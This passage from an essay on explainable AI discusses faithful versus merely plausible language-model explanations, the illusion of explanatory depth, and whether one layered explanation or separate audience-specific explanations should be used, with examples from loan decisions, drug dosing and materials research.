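Finzel's system takes every answer from a stored proof. If a language model supplies the answers instead, it can respond to any number of why-questions, including ones nobody has investigated. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a distinction by Jacovi and Goldberg between plausible explanations, which seem right to users, and faithful ones. Follow-up answers from a language model are likely to be plausible, because the model can make each one fit its earlier answers. After five consistent answers, a reader may therefore think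 the explanation is well founded when the answers only agree with each other.

Bengio and colleagues would require Scientist AI's explanations to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements. This should exclude explanations that contradict themselves, but a coherent explanation can still be wrong about how a system reached its answer.

A safer design would limit the language model to putting recorded results into words. If a reader asked about something the records didn't cover, the system would run a new intervention or reply that nobody had tested it. Each answer could also state the experiment behind it, so "it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas" would come with the result of swapping in the California features. Such a system would often have no answer, and users might prefer one that always gives one.

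### Satisfied too soon

If users drill down until they are satisfied, they will stop when they feel they understand, and that feeling is unreliable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises experiments by Rozenblit and Keil on the "illusion of explanatory depth". People thought they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Chromik and colleagues found a similar problem with AI. After seeing explanations of a model, people felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

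Coarse explanations may be especially likely to cause this illusion. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* reports that participants understood well what was stated in the explanations they found easiest, but misjudged what was left unstated. The top level of a navigable explanation is meant to be easy, and it leaves nearly everything unstated. The 2024 survey also cites a finding that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to illusory satisfaction. Novices, who are the most likely to start with the coarse answer, may therefore be the worst at judging when they need more detail.

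More detail doesn't always help. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, cites research showing that detail can distract people, and that learners defend oversimplified beliefs with arguments called "knowledge shields". Explanations can also persuade people when they shouldn't. Weld and Bansal cite Koehler's finding that simply giving people an explanation of a claim makes them think it more likely to be true, and Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with one part to explanations with several, even when the one-part explanations are less probable.

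Rozenblit and Keil's result suggests a better test than satisfaction. Their participants discovered gaps in their knowledge by trying to explain something, so a system could prompt readers to do the same before they stop. A pharmacist who has just learned that a model weighs numerals against units could try to predict how it will compare several new pairs of doses. Wrong predictions would show her that she needed the next level. This would take more effort than reading, and Conati's results suggest that many people would skip it if they could. A hospital could reasonably require it before letting staff rely on the model for doses.

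### One explanation or several?

Developers could write a separate explanation for each audience instead of a single one that everybody can expand for more detail. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 factors that mattered most, when $200 more income would have been enough to get her the loan. A short explanation written for applicants would serve her better than a long one, even if the long one were easy to navigate.

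People's questions also differ in more than how much detail they need. However many times the applicant asks why she was rejected, she won't learn how the system treats women in general, because that depends on other people's applications. A single sequence from coarse to fine therefore can't serve both her and a regulator.

Banks have another reason to prefer separate explanations. Telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have been enough reveals a threshold the bank may want to keep secret, and each further answer could reveal more. But if the bank writes separate explanations for the applicant and the regulator, nothing ensures that the two agree, and the applicant has no way to check hers.

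Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a compromise in which different audiences get different explanations based on the same evidence. Each explanation would say where it simplifies and link to supporting material, and a change in the evidence would prompt a review of every explanation that depends on it. They imagine an AI system that studies how an energy-storage material degrades. Equipment operators need to know the safe limits and when to call a specialist. Scientists need to know why two theories both fit the temperature records, and which experiment would decide between them. Both explanations draw on the same records, so an operator who doubts a limit can look up the measurements behind it, but neither explanation is a more detailed version of the other.

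Zhu and colleagues also consider giving users a separate, simpler model that they can question. They recommend comparing its predictions with those of the original and telling users where it is unreliable. The two models can stop matching when someone updates only one of them, and users may mistake the simpler model for the actual mechanism. Zhu and colleagues prefer a model that people can understand directly, if one would perform well enough.

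Basing every explanation on the same evidence has drawbacks too. Someone has to maintain the links, and privacy rules may prevent some readers from following them. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and they suggest that independent accounts may be necessary when people need to challenge it. For example, if the bank that concealed its discrimination keeps the records, every link in the applicant's explanation leads to something the bank chose to record. An outside auditor with access to the system could instead resubmit her application with only her sex changed.
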